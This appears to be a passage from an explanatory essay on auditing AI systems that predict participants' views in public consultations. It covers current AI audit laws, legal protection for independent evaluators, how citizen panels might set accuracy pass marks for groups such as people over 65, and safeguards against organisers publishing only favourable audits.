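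The New York law also has no pass mark. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish that figure, but the audit law does not stop it from using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Publishing results without a minimum standard can work if applicants or journalists act on them, but they had few reports to compare.

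### Whether current law requires an audit

None of the main recent AI laws seems to require an outside audit of a consultation's predictions. Most of them regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models, not the organisations that use those models to predict opinions.

| | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Would it test approval predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | No |
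| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers of general-purpose models, and developers and users of high-risk systems | Varies with the model and its use | Probably not |

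The New York details come from the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An organiser that rents a model from OpenAI is not a frontier developer, so it has no duties under any of the three state laws. OpenAI does have duties, but an audit of its safety practices would not show whether a consultation's prompt led the model to mispredict what people over 65 think about privacy.

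The EU AI Act comes closer because it also regulates how people use AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A consultation about chatbot rules is neither an election nor a referendum. A system that chose the arguments for an official referendum leaflet might qualify, depending on its purpose, but the Act would still let its provider check compliance without an outside body. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for some developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but those evaluations concern large-scale risks from the model itself.

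EU data protection law may be more useful to participants. A predicted rating that the organiser can link to a person is generally personal data, so the participant can ask for a copy. If enough participants did this and published how far the predictions were from their real opinions, they would have a crude audit, but it would be biased because people who suspect that the model mispredicted their opinions are more likely to ask for a copy.

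Until a law covers these systems, whoever commissions a consultation can require an audit in the contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend building AI audits into public procurement, especially for high-stakes uses. A city could withhold the last part of an organiser's fee until the auditor's report is published.

The law could also protect auditors who work without the organiser's cooperation. A researcher who submits a hostile text to a consultation to expose a weakness may be breaking its terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that discussed the need for "safe harbors", or legal protection for good-faith evaluators. For consultations, this protection should probably cover tests on a copy of the system but not on the live one, where a successful attack could change the slate that real participants get.

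### Who sets the pass mark

An auditor can measure how often a model is wrong, but how often is too often is partly a value judgement. Suppose an organiser has two models to choose from, and 20 of the 100 participants are over 65. The table gives the share of predictions within one level of the real rating:

| | Everyone | People over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 74% |
| Model B | 85% | 83% |

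For a typical statement, Model A makes a large error for about 10 people, about five of whom are over 65. Model B makes one for about 15 people, three or four of whom are over 65. People over 65 are a fifth of the participants but get about half of Model A's large errors. A pass mark of 88% overall would approve only Model A, while a pass mark of 80% for every age group would approve only Model B. An auditor can't use statistics to determine which rule is fairer.

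The organiser should not make this decision alone, because it has an interest in passing the audit. The auditor has no obvious right to make it either. Participants have a better claim, because the model might misrepresent them.

Asking the public has some precedent. The Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to discuss what would make an AI system politically biased, which produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. The organisation, which ran the process itself, reports more than 70% agreement across political groups on what counts as bias. This suggests that people who disagree about politics can agree on how to test a model, but it is weaker evidence that they could agree on a number, such as how many errors are acceptable.

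A consultation could do something similar on a small scale:

1. Before the model makes any predictions, the auditor draws 24 participants by lot and includes enough people from groups that models often predict badly.
2. The auditor shows them examples like Models A and B and explains what each kind of error could do to the slate.
3. Each panel member writes down the lowest accuracy they would accept for participants as a whole and for their own group.
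4. The auditor takes the median answer for the overall pass mark, and each group's own median for that group, and publishes them all before testing the model.

The separate medians protect minorities. If six of the 24 members are over 65 and want at least 85% accuracy for their age group, while the other 18 would accept 70%, a single median would be 70%, and the people with the most to lose would have no influence on the standard for their group. But with separate medians, a few demanding people could set a standard that no model can reach, so the auditor should cap each standard at test-retest agreement.

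Timing also matters, because once the slate is public, panel members have a reason to accept a lower standard if they like the slate and demand a higher one if they don't.

The pass mark also has to be precise. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from the July models was low but could still disagree about whether those models had crossed a threshold. In a consultation, a pass mark of "at least 85% of predictions within one level" is similarly ambiguous. If 88 of 100 randomly chosen predictions meet that standard, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, so the true figure could be below 85%. The rule should specify whether the measured figure or the entire confidence interval must be at least 85%.

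Even with a well-chosen pass mark, an organiser could hire several auditors and publish only a favourable report. If a mediocre model has a 50% chance of passing any one audit, it has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three independent audits. Registering each audit publicly before it starts would reveal which reports were never published. The contract could also require any advertisement that mentions the audit to give the result for the worst-predicted group. Instead of "Passed an independent audit", the advertisement would then say "85% of predictions within one level, but 62% for people over 65".

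A failed audit also needs consequences. The panel could agree in advance that if the model misses the pass mark, the organiser must let the participants vote on the candidate statements. That would give the organiser a reason to test the model properly before the auditor arrives, and participants would still get a say if the model failed.
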